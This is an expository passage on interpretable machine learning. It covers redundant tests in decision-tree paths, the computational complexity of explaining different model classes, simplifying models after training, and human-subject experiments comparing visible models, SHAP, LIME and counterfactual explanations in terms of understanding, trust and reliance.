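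For the defendant, $X$ contains prior offences and age. Taken literally, the formula fixes these at 2 offences and age 20. Izza and colleagues prefer to fix the ranges that appear on the path, two or three offences and 25 or younger, which gives the defendant more information. They point out that even these ranges are narrower than necessary, since this tree predicts a new offence for everyone 25 or younger with two or more prior offences.

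### Why trees test more than they need to

Suppose a lender sends an application to manual review if at least one of $m$ warning signs is present. Any decision tree that gets every application right has a path that tests all $m$ signs and on which only the last one is present, although that sign alone is enough to require a review.

For an application with no warning signs, the tree has to test all $m$ signs before it can output "no review", because any sign it skipped might have been present. An application with only the last of those signs follows the same path up to the last test, so it also goes through all $m$ tests. That sign alone guarantees the answer "review", so with 20 warning signs, 19 of the tests on the path are redundant. Reordering the tests or looking for a smaller tree doesn't help.

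Trees can contain redundant tests because each case must follow exactly one path. Any two paths must therefore differ on at least one test, and some tests on a path may only separate it from other paths with the same answer. A tree has no redundancy only if every test on every path is needed to guarantee that path's answer, and Izza and colleagues argue that few functions allow such a tree.

Even trees that an algorithm has made as simple as possible have the problem. Optimal sparse trees minimise a combination of errors and size. One published example predicts from five squares of a tic-tac-toe board whether X has won. On its longest path, the tree finds no X in the centre, the top left or the bottom left, finds an X in both right-hand corners, and predicts a win. The two right-hand corners would have been enough, since the tree predicts a win for all eight ways of filling in the other three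 squares. Three of the five tests, or 60%, are redundant. (Two corners don't win a game of tic-tac-toe, so the prediction may well be wrong. The tree has an accuracy of 83%.)

In the four trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two algorithms for training optimal sparse trees, 55% to 75% of each tree's paths contained redundant features. The four trees have only 29 paths in total, with five to nine each. In experiments with ordinary trees on 67 public datasets, an average of 32.1% of paths were redundant in trees trained with one tool, which its makers designed for interpretability, and 46.9% in trees trained with another. All 24 of the textbook and survey trees that Izza and colleagues list have at least one redundant path, and several of these trees have only three paths.

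Paths in deep trees can be far more redundant. On a thyroid disease dataset, one path contained 40 tests, while each of its abductive explanations contained five or six features. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the redundancy, because a deep tree often tests the same feature several times.

### Removing the redundant tests

An explanation guarantees the answer if it blocks every path that leads to a different one. The tic-tac-toe tree has three paths that end in "no win". Each conflicts with the path in the example on at least one square:

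| Path to "no win" | Squares where it conflicts with the example |
|---|---|
| No X in the centre, top left or bottom right | Bottom right |
| X in the bottom right, but not in the centre, top left, bottom left or top right | Top right |
| X in the top left, but not in the centre, bottom left or top right | Top left, top right |

Blocking all three paths requires fixing at least one square from each row of the right-hand column. Mathematicians call such a choice a hitting set. Izza and colleagues' simplest method starts with all the features on the path and tries to drop them one at a time. If every row still contains a fixed square, the feature stays out; otherwise it goes back in. Here the centre, the top left and the bottom left can all be dropped. The bottom right has to stay because of the top row, and the top right because of the middle row.

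There are at most as many rows as paths in the tree, and the method considers each feature once, so the work grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. A related method that avoids listing all the paths took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for one training tool and 0.29 seconds for the other.

The result is irreducible, but it isn't always the smallest possible explanation. Suppose the rows are {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}. Fixing a alone would hit all three, but if the method drops a first, it has to keep b, c and d.

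Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method always solves it in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Trees can produce the hard versions of this problem, because one can build a tree around any collection of sets. Each set gets a switch, and the tree tests the switches in order. At the first switch that is on, the tree tests the features in that set and answers "no" if all of them are off. In every other case, it answers "yes".

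Suppose all the switches are off and all the other features are on. To guarantee the "yes", an explanation must fix either the switch or one of the features for each set. Fixing a switch covers only one set, so replacing it with a feature from that set never makes the explanation larger. The smallest explanation therefore gives a smallest hitting set, and a fast way to find the explanation would also be a fast way to find the hitting set.

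### Which models are easy to explain

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this kind of result to compare classes of models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. They proposed that one class is more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question is computationally easier to answer for the first class.

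| Question about the model | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features change the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these feature values guarantee the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can at most $k$ feature values guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
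| How many inputs with these feature values get a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every entry other than "polynomial" means that no fast general method is known. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ is probably harder than NP. Finding a small guarantee for a neural network requires searching through sets of features, and checking even one set requires a second hard search, for an input that breaks the guarantee.

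Linear classifiers are easy to explain in this sense because the features don't interact. Suppose a checklist has four items worth 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the pass mark is 6. Someone with all four items scores 13, which leaves exactly enough spare points to lose the items worth 1, 2 and 4, so the six-point item alone guarantees the pass. In general, dropping the items worth the fewest points until the spare points run out leaves a smallest explanation.

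But it is harder to work out what share of inputs would pass with a linear classifier than with a tree. For a tree, one can add up the shares of the paths that end in "yes", but for a checklist one has to count the combinations of items that reach the pass mark, and no shortcut is known for long checklists with arbitrary points. So neither kind of model is easier to explain in general. None of the four questions is easier to answer for neural networks than for trees or linear classifiers, and Barceló and colleagues also show that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones.

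They don't claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability, and it leaves a lot out. A tree with a million paths gets the same rating as one with five, although nobody could read the larger tree. The results also describe the worst case. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) notes that programs for solving NP-hard problems, some of which he helped develop, often work well in practice. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) named scaling to complex models as the best-known limitation of the logic-based approach. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) is later theoretical work on when ensembles can be explained efficiently.

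### Is a path with redundant tests a bad explanation?

Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not call decision trees interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. A path with redundant tests fails that definition, but it is still a true record of the computation. The tree did test for juvenile crimes, and an auditor who wants to check that the software ran correctly needs to know about every test.

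An abductive explanation lists features that were enough to guarantee the model's answer, which are not always the features the model used. Suppose a tic-tac-toe board has an X in all four corners but not in the centre. The tree tests the centre, the top left and the bottom left, and predicts a win. The two left-hand corners guarantee that prediction, but so do the two right-hand corners, which the tree never tested for this board. "X has both right-hand corners" is therefore a correct abductive explanation but a false account of how the tree reached its answer. Izza and colleagues avoid such explanations by considering only features on the path the tree followed.

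Another objection is that the guarantee covers inputs that may never occur. Suppose a lender's model refuses unemployed applicants unless their salary is above $100,000. The abductive explanation for an unemployed applicant with no salary contains both facts, because the model would approve an unemployed person with a high salary. If no such person exists, being unemployed is enough to guarantee refusal, and the explanation includes the salary only to rule out an impossible case.

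This is a fair criticism of abductive explanations, but it doesn't weaken the finding about trees. A test that makes no difference on any input also makes none on realistic inputs. Ruling out impossible inputs can only reveal more redundancy, so the percentages above are, if anything, too low. Izza and colleagues' method can also take such constraints into account with little extra computation, if the constraints are known and can be written as simple if-then rules. *Hard to Explain* (2024) examines the complexity of explanations that only have to hold for inputs from the distribution the model was meant for.

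Rule lists can mislead in the opposite direction, because the rule that applies may contain too few conditions. Marques-Silva prints a list of seven rules on six yes-or-no features, and the sixth rule is "if $x_6$, answer 0". But $x_6$ doesn't guarantee a 0, since the first rule gives a 1 to every case with both $x_1$ and $x_3$. A case reaches the sixth rule only after failing the first five, which together mention five features. The only abductive explanation is that $x_1$ is true, $x_3$ is false and $x_6$ is true. The reader can't get this from the sixth rule alone and would have to work it out from the whole list.

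The argument is therefore stronger against reading a reason directly off the model than against interpretable models themselves, because the same tree that gives the defendant a misleading path also lets someone compute an exact explanation in a fraction of a second. Izza and colleagues come close to this view when they write that calling trees interpretable is justified by how efficiently one can compute rigorous explanations of them.

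### When a readable model is hard to read

Some models from interpretable families are too large to understand as a whole. One of the trees in Izza and colleagues' experiments has 9,969 nodes. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) describes such trees as transparent but no longer interpretable as a whole, although one can still extract a short rule for a particular case. Even with a small tree, people tend to assume that the feature at the top is the most important, which is not always true.

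A linear formula can be short and still mislead if its features are correlated. Suppose the lender records both years employed and years since the applicant's first payslip, and the two are equal for almost everyone. For these applicants, the following terms contribute the same amount to the score:

$$3 \times \text{employed} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5 \times \text{employed} - 2 \times \text{since first payslip}$$

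Another year in her job would earn an applicant 3 points, because it adds a year to both her time in that job and her working life. If she saw the version with two terms, she might think that the year would earn her 5 points and that a long working life counted against her. Each coefficient correctly describes what happens when one feature changes and the other stays the same, but for most applicants this never happens.

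Sokol and Vogt also mention linear models whose inputs are embeddings, lists of numbers that another model has computed from text or images. Even a short formula of this kind fails Lipton's condition that each input should have an intuitive meaning of its own.

### Shortening a model after training

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, studied what happens when someone shortens a model that is already interpretable. They started with a classifier that multiplies the features together, each raised to a power:

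$$z(x) = \alpha \prod_j x_j^{\beta_j}$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the predicted risk rises with features that have positive exponents and falls with features that have negative ones. For one dataset on loan defaults, the fitted equation was a product of all 42 features, which the researchers reduced to a rule with seven. The rule predicts default when the total interest received and the time since the last payment are high, the total payment and the last payment are low, and so on.

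They shortened the equations in several ways. Pruning removes the features with the smallest exponents. A directional rule does this too, and replaces each remaining exponent with 1 or −1, which keeps the direction of each effect but not its size. A scorecard replaces each feature with a yes-or-no condition worth a whole number of points, and a tally gives every condition one point.

In the worked example, credit utilisation, months employed and age have exponents of 1.4, −0.9 and −0.4. The scorecard gives 5 points for high utilisation, 3 for short employment and 1 for low age. An older applicant with high utilisation and short employment gets 8 points, above the threshold of 6, so the scorecard flags the application. The tally flags it too, because the applicant meets two of its conditions.

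One can estimate in advance how much some of these changes matter. If every feature lies between ½ and 2, removing age can change $z$ by a factor of at most $2^{0.4}$, or about 1.3, whereas removing utilisation could change it by a factor of about 2.6. For the directional rule, Lumadjeng and colleagues derive the correlation $\rho$ between the logarithms of the old and new scores. Under an assumption about the shape of the data, the agreement between the two rankings is then

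$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho)$$

where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. If the logarithms of the three features in the example were uncorrelated and equally variable, $\rho$ would be 0.91 and $\tau$ about 0.73. The directional rule would then put about 86% of pairs of applicants in the same order as the equation and reverse the other 14%.

Across four financial datasets, Lumadjeng and colleagues found that pruning barely reduced predictive performance, partly because they chose the number of features to keep so that performance on validation data would stay within a fixed tolerance. The more informative result is how short an equation can become under that condition. The simplified rules' agreement with the original equation could also fall faster than their predictive performance. A short rule may therefore predict defaults about as well as the equation but disagree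 with it about particular people. Finance professionals and AI researchers found the simplified forms easier to read, but their preferences depended on their background.

If the lender replaces the equation with the seven-feature rule, the rule is the model, and showing it to an applicant is a perfectly faithful explanation. Lumadjeng and colleagues evaluated their rules this way, as classifiers in their own right. If the lender keeps using the equation to make decisions and only shows applicants the rule, the rule is a surrogate for the equation.

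### Where an explanation gets its information

The abductive explanation of a tree path is awkward to classify because it is post-hoc but not an approximation. Sokol and Vogt argue that where an explanation gets its information matters more than the usual division between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. They call an insight endogenous if it comes directly from the model and is stated in terms of the model's own features. An exogenous insight comes from a separate explanatory model, such as a surrogate, or from a different representation of the data.

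On this view, it matters little when an explanation is produced. A counterfactual that an algorithm finds by comparing neighbouring leaves of a decision tree is endogenous, even though the algorithm runs after training. LIME's coefficients are exogenous because they belong to another model, so applying LIME to a decision tree would still produce an exogenous explanation, even though the tree itself is readable.

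The distinction also separates the source of the information from the reasoning done with it. A person or an algorithm might work out a counterfactual from a printed tree, and if both do it correctly, they get the same result. Leaving the work to an algorithm therefore needn't make the explanation less faithful, and it could help people who lack the technical knowledge to read the model.

But Sokol and Vogt go too far when they write that endogenous insights are guaranteed to be truthful. The directional rule comes from the equation's exponents and uses the same features, yet it can rank applicants differently from the equation. Extracting information from the model prevents one kind of error, but leaving out too much can cause another.

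### Explaining the model and explaining the world

In the loan-default equation, the predicted risk rises with the total interest the lender has received. It's hard to see how receiving interest could cause a default. Perhaps lenders charge risky borrowers higher rates, so high interest reflects a risk that was already there. The equation shows that the model uses this feature, but not whether this explanation is right.

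Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this gap remains however good the model and explanation are. Scientists often train a model to predict some phenomenon, explain the model, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. They usually check that the model is reliable, meaning its predictions match what happens in the world, and that the explanation is faithful to the model. Neither check involves the causes or mechanisms behind the phenomenon, so even perfect scores on both wouldn't show that the model works the way the world does.

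An explanation can still suggest how the phenomenon might work. But Oh and Jin argue that scientists need other support before taking even that suggestion seriously, such as an independent theory, evidence from similar systems they already understand, or an experiment. The pancreas study in Oh's earlier defence of post-hoc explanation had such support, because the researchers went back and measured the tissue.

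Oh and Jin write about opaque models, but their argument seems to apply equally to interpretable ones. It already allows for perfectly faithful explanations, and a model that is its own explanation is perfectly faithful. For example, the two payslip formulas predict equally well for almost everyone, and each explains itself perfectly, yet they differ on whether a longer working life, with the same years of employment, makes someone a worse risk. They can't both be right, and reading them more carefully won't settle the question.

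An interpretable model does make it easier to look for the missing evidence, though that evidence still has to come from data about borrowers. A credit expert who sees the −2 can question it and check how people with gaps in their employment actually repay. She couldn't do this with only the model's predictions, and with a post-hoc explanation she would first have to find out whether the −2 was really in the model.

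This may not matter to the refused applicant if she only wants to know why the lender turned her down, because the lender's formula contains the answer even if it is wrong about the world. It matters more if she asks for advice. The lender can truthfully tell her that another year of employment would raise her score by 3 points, but the formula can't show whether the extra year would also make her more likely to repay the loan.

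## Do people understand more from the model or from an explanation of it?

A lender's formula contains the answer to almost any question a refused applicant could ask about the refusal. Only an experiment can show whether she would find the answer there or do better with a separate explanation. Researchers have run many experiments on explanations, but few have directly compared giving people the formula with giving them an explanation of it.

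### One refused loan, four explanations

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, made the comparison with 400 adults in France, who matched the population in age and gender. They imagined applying to a bank for a loan of €1,500 over 26 months and being refused by an algorithm. The algorithm used six facts: the loan amount, its duration, the instalments as a share of income, the applicant's years of employment, their property (a car) and the number of loans the bank had approved before.

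One group of 100 people was told nothing more. Another group saw a points system, in which each fact earned points and a high enough total meant approval. The points came from the whole-number coefficients of a logistic regression, so these people saw the model itself. A small neural network made the decision for the other two groups. One saw Shapley values for the six facts, and the other saw counterfactuals, which gave the loan amount and the duration at which the refusal would have become an approval. John-Mathews chose a case where the two models had the same post-hoc explanation, to make the groups easier to compare.

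Everyone first rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 and then answered six test questions, two on each of three abilities.

| Average score | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what to change, tested (out of 2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Knowing what to change, self-rated | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Predicting other cases, tested (out of 2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
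| Predicting other cases, self-rated | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Knowing what counted for or against, tested (out of 2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Understanding the algorithm, self-rated | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |

For the questions about what to change, participants had to say which new amount and which new duration would improve the applicant's chances. People who saw Shapley values did hardly better on these questions than people who saw no explanation, yet they felt clearly more able to change their request. They seem to have read the numbers as advice, the same mistake a reader could make with the zero for employment in the earlier loan example.

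The counterfactual group had an easier task because their explanation was about exactly these two features. They still averaged only 1.05 correct answers out of two, about what someone would get by guessing between the two definite answers. This may be partly because the right answer under the bank's model was to ask for €3,500 rather than €1,000, which a reader who believes that banks prefer small loans could easily dismiss. The group without an explanation scored well below the guessing level, which fits this account, although "I don't know" answers also lowered the scores.

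John-Mathews tested prediction by asking what would happen if the applicant owned life insurance instead of a car, or had more approved loans in the past. People who had the points system, which covers such cases, did best. The counterfactual group did worse than people who saw no explanation, but felt better able to predict. John-Mathews suggests that counterfactuals draw attention to the features they mention and away from the rest, and could therefore be used to manipulate people. That is plausible, but the evidence that counterfactuals made predictions worse is thin. The p-value is 0.02, in a table of 18 such comparisons, and about one of those would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

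People shown Shapley values scored higher, 1.52 to 1.36, on what had counted for or against the application. The sign of an attribution answers that question, so the reader only has to look it up. The difference could also be chance, because John-Mathews compared each group only with the group that saw no explanation. Only the points system did statistically significantly better than no explanation on all three tested scores and all three self-ratings.

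Researchers often summarise results like these as a gain in simulatability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

where accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that a reader predicts correctly. If one treats John-Mathews's prediction questions this way, the gain is 22 percentage points for the points system, 1 point for Shapley values and −11 points for counterfactuals. In the 2026 paper, the reader is another trained model, which is much cheaper than a panel of people. Such a stand-in would probably not share the French applicants' ideas about what banks like, and those ideas may have affected the scores.

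John-Mathews's study is a short paper with preliminary results. It covers one hypothetical refusal by a model with six features, and it uses only two questions to measure ability, which is crude. A points system with sixty lines might have done much worse.

### A visible model and a hidden one

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, that varied how much of a model people had to read. The participants, 3,800 online workers in the US, estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression.

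The researchers used a two-by-two design. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, with the same eight facts and the same prediction for each, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who could see the coefficients of the eight-feature model did worse than people who saw no coefficients.

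Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. Their own estimates were as far from the model's predictions with the visible two-feature model as with the hidden eight-feature one. On ordinary apartments, the model was better than they were, and they would have been most accurate if they had copied it.

The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and didn't factor in the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. Participants with any version of the model overpriced this apartment compared with people who had no model. Those who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices a tenth as high to match the rest of the country, gave the same results.

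The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. Every participant priced all 12 apartments before hearing about a model, and then revised the prices. If $u_1$ is the first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and revises the guess to $1.1 million has given the advice a weight of 0.25. People gave about the same weight to the visible two-feature model as to the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who saw the coefficients were as good as everyone else at correcting the model's large errors.

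Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why the effect had vanished. In the earlier experiments, people who understood the model well had just written down a guess close to its inflated price, and they may have stuck to that number. Or the coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, the researchers dropped the guessing step and showed half the participants a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

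People who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices when they got no warning. When people were warned, the researchers found no significant difference, though the p-value was 0.10 for the stranger of the two apartments (three bathrooms in 350 square feet), so a small effect may remain. Distraction is the better explanation, since the problem persisted without the guessing step and largely disappeared once people looked at the right facts. The researchers suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's details until someone asks for them.

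These experiments compare a visible model with a hidden one. No group saw SHAP values, a LIME explanation or a counterfactual, so the results are not evidence that post-hoc explanations are better. A chart with a large bar for "three bathrooms" might have alerted people to the problem, or it might have distracted them as the coefficients did. The participants were also laypeople, and they used only one kind of model. Those given the two-feature version may have thought it crude because they could see six facts that it ignored.

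### Trying the model out

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) let some people experiment with a model instead of only reading about it. The linear model used 15 attributes to sort applicants to a US graduate school into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Each of the 199 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms, used one of five web pages and answered 12 questions.

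On the white-box pages, a bar chart showed how an applicant's weighted attributes added up to the decision. The black-box pages showed only attributes and decisions. On the interactive pages, people could change any attribute and see the resulting decision, while the static pages had a fixed set of applicants. The control group saw only a list of attributes.

| Page | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
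|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static, black-box | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, white-box | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Seeing the model's workings added 0.6 to 0.8 correct answers, and being able to experiment added 1.5 to 1.8. Cheng and colleagues report larger gains of about one and two answers, apparently because their regression counts the control group as static and black-box. They also write that all four explanations improved on the control page, but in their results the difference between the static black-box page and the control page was not statistically significant.

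People who experimented with a hidden model therefore got about one more answer right than people who looked at a static picture of a visible one. With only about 40 people per group, that gap is uncertain, but it suggests that a faithful display is of limited use if people can't try different inputs. Changing one attribute of a black box's input produces a counterfactual, and unlike the loan applicants in France, these participants could choose which counterfactuals to see. The interactive pages took about twice as long as the control page.

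The white-box bar chart falls somewhere between the model and an explanation of it. It shows how each attribute contributes to one applicant's score, so it looks much like a feature attribution, but because the model is linear, the bars are the actual terms of the sum. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people would cope with the formula alone.

Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three attributes in some questions. If they had asked whether higher grades help an applicant, most people would have said yes without learning anything about the model.

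The white-box pages improved people's understanding of the algorithm, but people did not feel that they understood it better, perhaps because the chart showed them how complicated the decision was. French consumers who saw Shapley values felt that they understood better when they did not, so self-ratings can be wrong in either direction.

### When the details confuse people

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) found no overall advantage for interpretable models. They recruited 168 education workers, who saw models that predict whether a student will fail, and 168 real estate workers, who saw models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one interpretable model (a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram) and one black box (a random forest with or without SHAP values).

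Participants predicted the model's output for one student or house and then named the model's most important feature. On average, they did about equally well with interpretable models and black boxes. They predicted outputs best with the black box alone in education and with the black box plus SHAP in housing.

People were worst at naming the most important feature when they had the tree. Many chose the feature at the root, or one at the end of a branch, although the researchers had told them how important each feature was. This mistake is easy to make from the diagram, because the root is at the top and every case passes through it. But a test can be on a case's path without affecting the answer, as the redundant paths in published trees show.

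The linear formula was good for finding the most important feature but confused many people. Of the education workers who saw it, 53% scored high on questions about confusion, compared with 38% for the black box with SHAP, 27% for the tree and 20% for the black box alone. Confused people predicted outputs much worse, except with the black box alone. Those who weren't confused did best overall, so the extra detail seems to have helped people who could follow it.

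This doesn't show that a black box explains itself as well as a readable model does, for two reasons. First, everyone, including the people with the "bare" black box, began by seeing a summary of how much each feature mattered to the model overall, which is already a post-hoc explanation. Someone who learns from it that past failures matter most can probably guess the output for a student who has failed three courses. Second, the prediction task was a single yes-or-no question per model, which a person may get right without understanding much. John-Mathews's questions about unfamiliar changes were harder to answer from a summary.

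Bell and colleagues admit that the other task was also confusing. They showed participants one student or house but asked about the model as a whole, and some participants answered only for that case. With a tree, the right feature for one case could easily differ from the right feature for the whole model.

How an interpretable model is presented also affects how well people understand it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) describes an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which decision tables were easier to understand than trees or rules that did the same job. The loan table with one row per number of open loans is a decision table. The paper also describes an experiment in which Lim and colleagues gave users of a decision tree answers to different kinds of questions, and answers to "Why?" led to the best understanding. So even people who have an interpretable model may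 benefit from an explanation derived from it.

### Following LIME and SHAP

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested LIME and SHAP on 46 people with training in machine learning or data science, most of whom had never used such methods. A neural network used five features to sort Boston apartments into three price classes. Participants studied LIME or SHAP charts for three apartments in the cheapest class and then answered questions about how the features would affect a new one.

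With SHAP, people understood significantly less when the new apartment was close to the boundary between two classes. This is a serious weakness for explaining refusals, since the people a small change could help are those who narrowly missed approval, like the refused loan applicant who had 23 of the 25 points needed.

People predicted the network's outputs about equally well with LIME and SHAP. Their predictions improved when Jalali and colleagues added charts for cases the network had got wrong and for counterfactual cases, and were then better with LIME than with SHAP. Three similar examples from one class don't seem to show where the class ends.

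Jalali and colleagues replaced the feature names with codes because participants in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about things like crime rates instead of reading the charts. The codes make the test a better measure of how well people read the charts, but real users will see the names and have the same ideas.

Similar past cases may be more useful than either method. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) examines whether AI models can replace people in studies of explanations, using two sets of human results as a benchmark. On a census data task, people gave the most correct answers when they had the AI's prediction and similar past cases, fewer when they had no AI help, and fewest when they had the prediction and a LIME explanation. On a biography task, people gave more correct answers with LIME than with no help, but fewer than with similar cases. In the paper's own setup, the past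 cases come with their correct answers. If the human studies did the same, the cases would help people answer correctly even if they learned nothing about the model.

Clinicians also rated LIME poorly. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten doctors rated explanations of a heart-disease model's predictions for three patients. The average rating out of 5 was 4.5 for a SHAP chart of the most important features overall, 4.2 for counterfactuals and 3.1 for LIME, which one commenter called too technical for routine use. The study did not test what the doctors had understood. Given John-Mathews's results, the 4.5 is evidence that doctors like the chart, but little evidence that they understand the model better because of it.

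### Trust and reliance

People often recommend interpretability as a way to make users trust a model. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does. In the study, 1,511 people predicted whether speed-dating couples would want a second date. They made each prediction alone, then revised it after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw which variables influenced the AI's predictions in general, or its prediction for that couple. Half the groups learned the true outcome after each revised prediction.

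Neither kind of interpretation reliably increased the weight people gave to the AI's advice. Feedback on the outcomes did, and by much more, but neither interpretation nor feedback improved the predictions by much. Ahn and colleagues used a signed measure of weight, which shows when people move past the advice or away from it. If someone's first answer is 40% and the AI's is 60%, a final answer of 70% has a weight of 1.5 and one of 30% has a weight of −0.5. Feedback made both more common, and the people who went against the advice had often followed earlier advice that turned out badly.

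Cheng and colleagues likewise found no effect on trust, even among people who had come to understand the admissions model. Some participants objected to any machine making such a decision, and others wanted to plead their case to a person. Better explanations wouldn't change either view. More trust also isn't always an improvement, since misleading explanations persuaded the law students to accept a biased model.

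A better goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for one kind of advice and 3.8 for another. All of the gain came from cases where the AI was right, in which the share of people who followed it rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the AI was wrong, 40.0% of people overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

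A change like this looks like better judgement only because the AI is usually right. Taking both changes at face value, the explanations would raise appropriate reliance by about 3.3 points for an AI that is right 80% of the time:

$$0.8 \times 4.7 - 0.2 \times 2.3 \approx 3.3$$

The same behaviour would lower it by about 0.9 points with an AI that is right 20% of the time. The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

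### How experts read explanations

Most of these participants were laypeople, and experts might use explanations more critically. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. Participants saw images marked with the regions that had supposedly mattered to a classifier, and a score for how faithful this explanation was. They then said whether they would recommend the classifier. The researchers had drawn the regions by hand and made up the scores, so that they could vary how faithful an explanation appeared separately from whether it made sense.

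In one task, the classifier distinguished two lung conditions on chest X-rays, which the doctors could do and the students couldn't. In another, it distinguished male from female monarch butterflies, and the researchers taught only the students how to do this. In both tasks, the people who knew the subject trusted classifiers whose highlighted regions matched what they knew, regardless of the faithfulness score. The people who didn't know the subject tended to go by the score, though this result was not always significant. The students behaved like experts once they had learned about butterflies, so the difference comes from knowing the subject, not from being a doctor.

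Judging a post-hoc explanation by whether it seems sensible is a bad habit, because an unfaithful explanation can highlight a medically sensible region while the classifier relies on a different one. The habit does less harm when an expert reads an interpretable model, because a sensible coefficient is part of the model itself. It can still lead the expert to reject a correct but surprising coefficient. Laypeople outside a laboratory are also worse off than Han and colleagues' participants, since explanations rarely come with a reliable faithfulness score.

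Expertise can still protect people from bad advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that in Xu and colleagues' experiments on skin diagnoses, explanations made laypeople more likely to accept the AI's answer uncritically, while experienced physicians were more resistant to incorrect advice. But the same paper concludes that almost every kind of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians in general give to AI advice, without necessarily making them better at spotting wrong advice. Ahn and colleagues cite a similar study by Wang and Yin, in which explanations helped people rely on a model more appropriately only when they knew something about the subject, and then only with two of the four formats.

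### Why the task matters

When people try to predict a model's output, the correct answer is whatever the model would give, even if that is an absurd apartment price. They need only accurate information about the model in a form short enough to use, which is why the two-feature formula and the six-line points system worked so well. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), an experiment in which people predict an AI's decisions from explanations, describes being able to predict a model's output as a minimal requirement and cautions that it doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions with an AI's help.

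Working out what to change in the input to get a different output is harder than predicting the output, because one has to reason backwards. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people who had learned to use rules or weighted sums did worse on such questions than on ordinary predictions. Predicting the refused applicant's score from the lender's formula takes a single sum, but finding out how she could have got the loan requires noticing that she is two points short and then searching for a change worth at least two. A counterfactual explanation spares her that search, but only for the changes it mentions.

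To catch a model's mistakes, people need knowledge that no explanation of the model contains. The $350,000 coefficient showed exactly how much the model added to an apartment's predicted price for each bathroom. But while they were busy with the numbers, participants had to supply for themselves the fact that a third bathroom adds little to the value of a one-bedroom apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did use the coefficients to find this weakness. They saw in advance that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments accordingly. An auditor could look for such weaknesses before anyone uses a model, and then arrange for warnings on the cases it handles badly.

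To rely on a model appropriately, a person has to know roughly what it does and recognise when it fails. An explanation that helps only with the first can make the model's wrong advice more convincing.

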